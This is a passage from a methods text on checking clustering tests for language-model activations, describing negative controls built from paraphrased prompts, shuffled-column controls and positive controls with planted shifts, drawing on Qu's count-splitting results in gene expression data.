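This check changes the size of Σ but not its shape. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the noise in different columns is uncorrelated, the true variance along some direction could be ten times the assumed variance, and rescaling Σ by the suggested factors would not reveal the error.

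### Negative and positive controls

When wording is the source of noise, an analyst can build a negative control from many paraphrases of a single prompt. Every row then has the same mean by definition, so any difference the test finds between clusters is a false positive. Unlike a table simulated from the assumed Σ, this control can reveal that Σ is wrong or that the noise isn't Gaussian. Testing a simulated table is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can expose leaks and programming errors.

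The control should have as many rows as the real table. If the assumed variance is 10% too low, a control with 200 rows gives false positives about 9% of the time, which is easy to overlook, but a larger real table could give them far more often. The analyst also needs paraphrases of several prompts, because one prompt may have unusually stable activations.

Shuffled columns are another option, and they can help locate a leak, as Qu's shuffled genes did. With the two-part split, the false positive rate was 38% for shuffled genes included in the topic model but only 8.5% for those left out, which pointed to the encoder as the source. For activations, the analyst could shuffle the values in some columns among similar prompts and test whether the clusters differ in those columns. Shuffling destroys the correlations between those columns and the rest, so this control would miss false positives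 caused by correlated noise.

For a positive control, the analyst can add a fixed vector to half of the rows in the negative control before thinning, and vary the vector's length to find the smallest difference that the procedure usually detects. In a one-column table of 200 rows with ε = 0.5, the two groups must be about 1.4 noise standard deviations apart for the test to detect them 80% of the time. The required distance is usually greater in a table with many columns. A result that isn't significant is hard to interpret without knowing the smallest difference the procedure can usually detect.

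A planted shift is the same for every row in a group, so it may be easier to find than real structure, which can be uneven or curved. A control much stronger than the expected effect can also make thinning look more sensitive than it will be in the real analysis. As one positive control, Qu used blood cells treated with interferon, a protein that strongly activates a known set of genes. Splitting the counts recovered about 24 of these genes, as many as reusing all the counts did. In cells from lupus patients and healthy donors, where the interferon signal arises naturally, splitting recovered about 14 on average, while reusing the counts recovered about 26.
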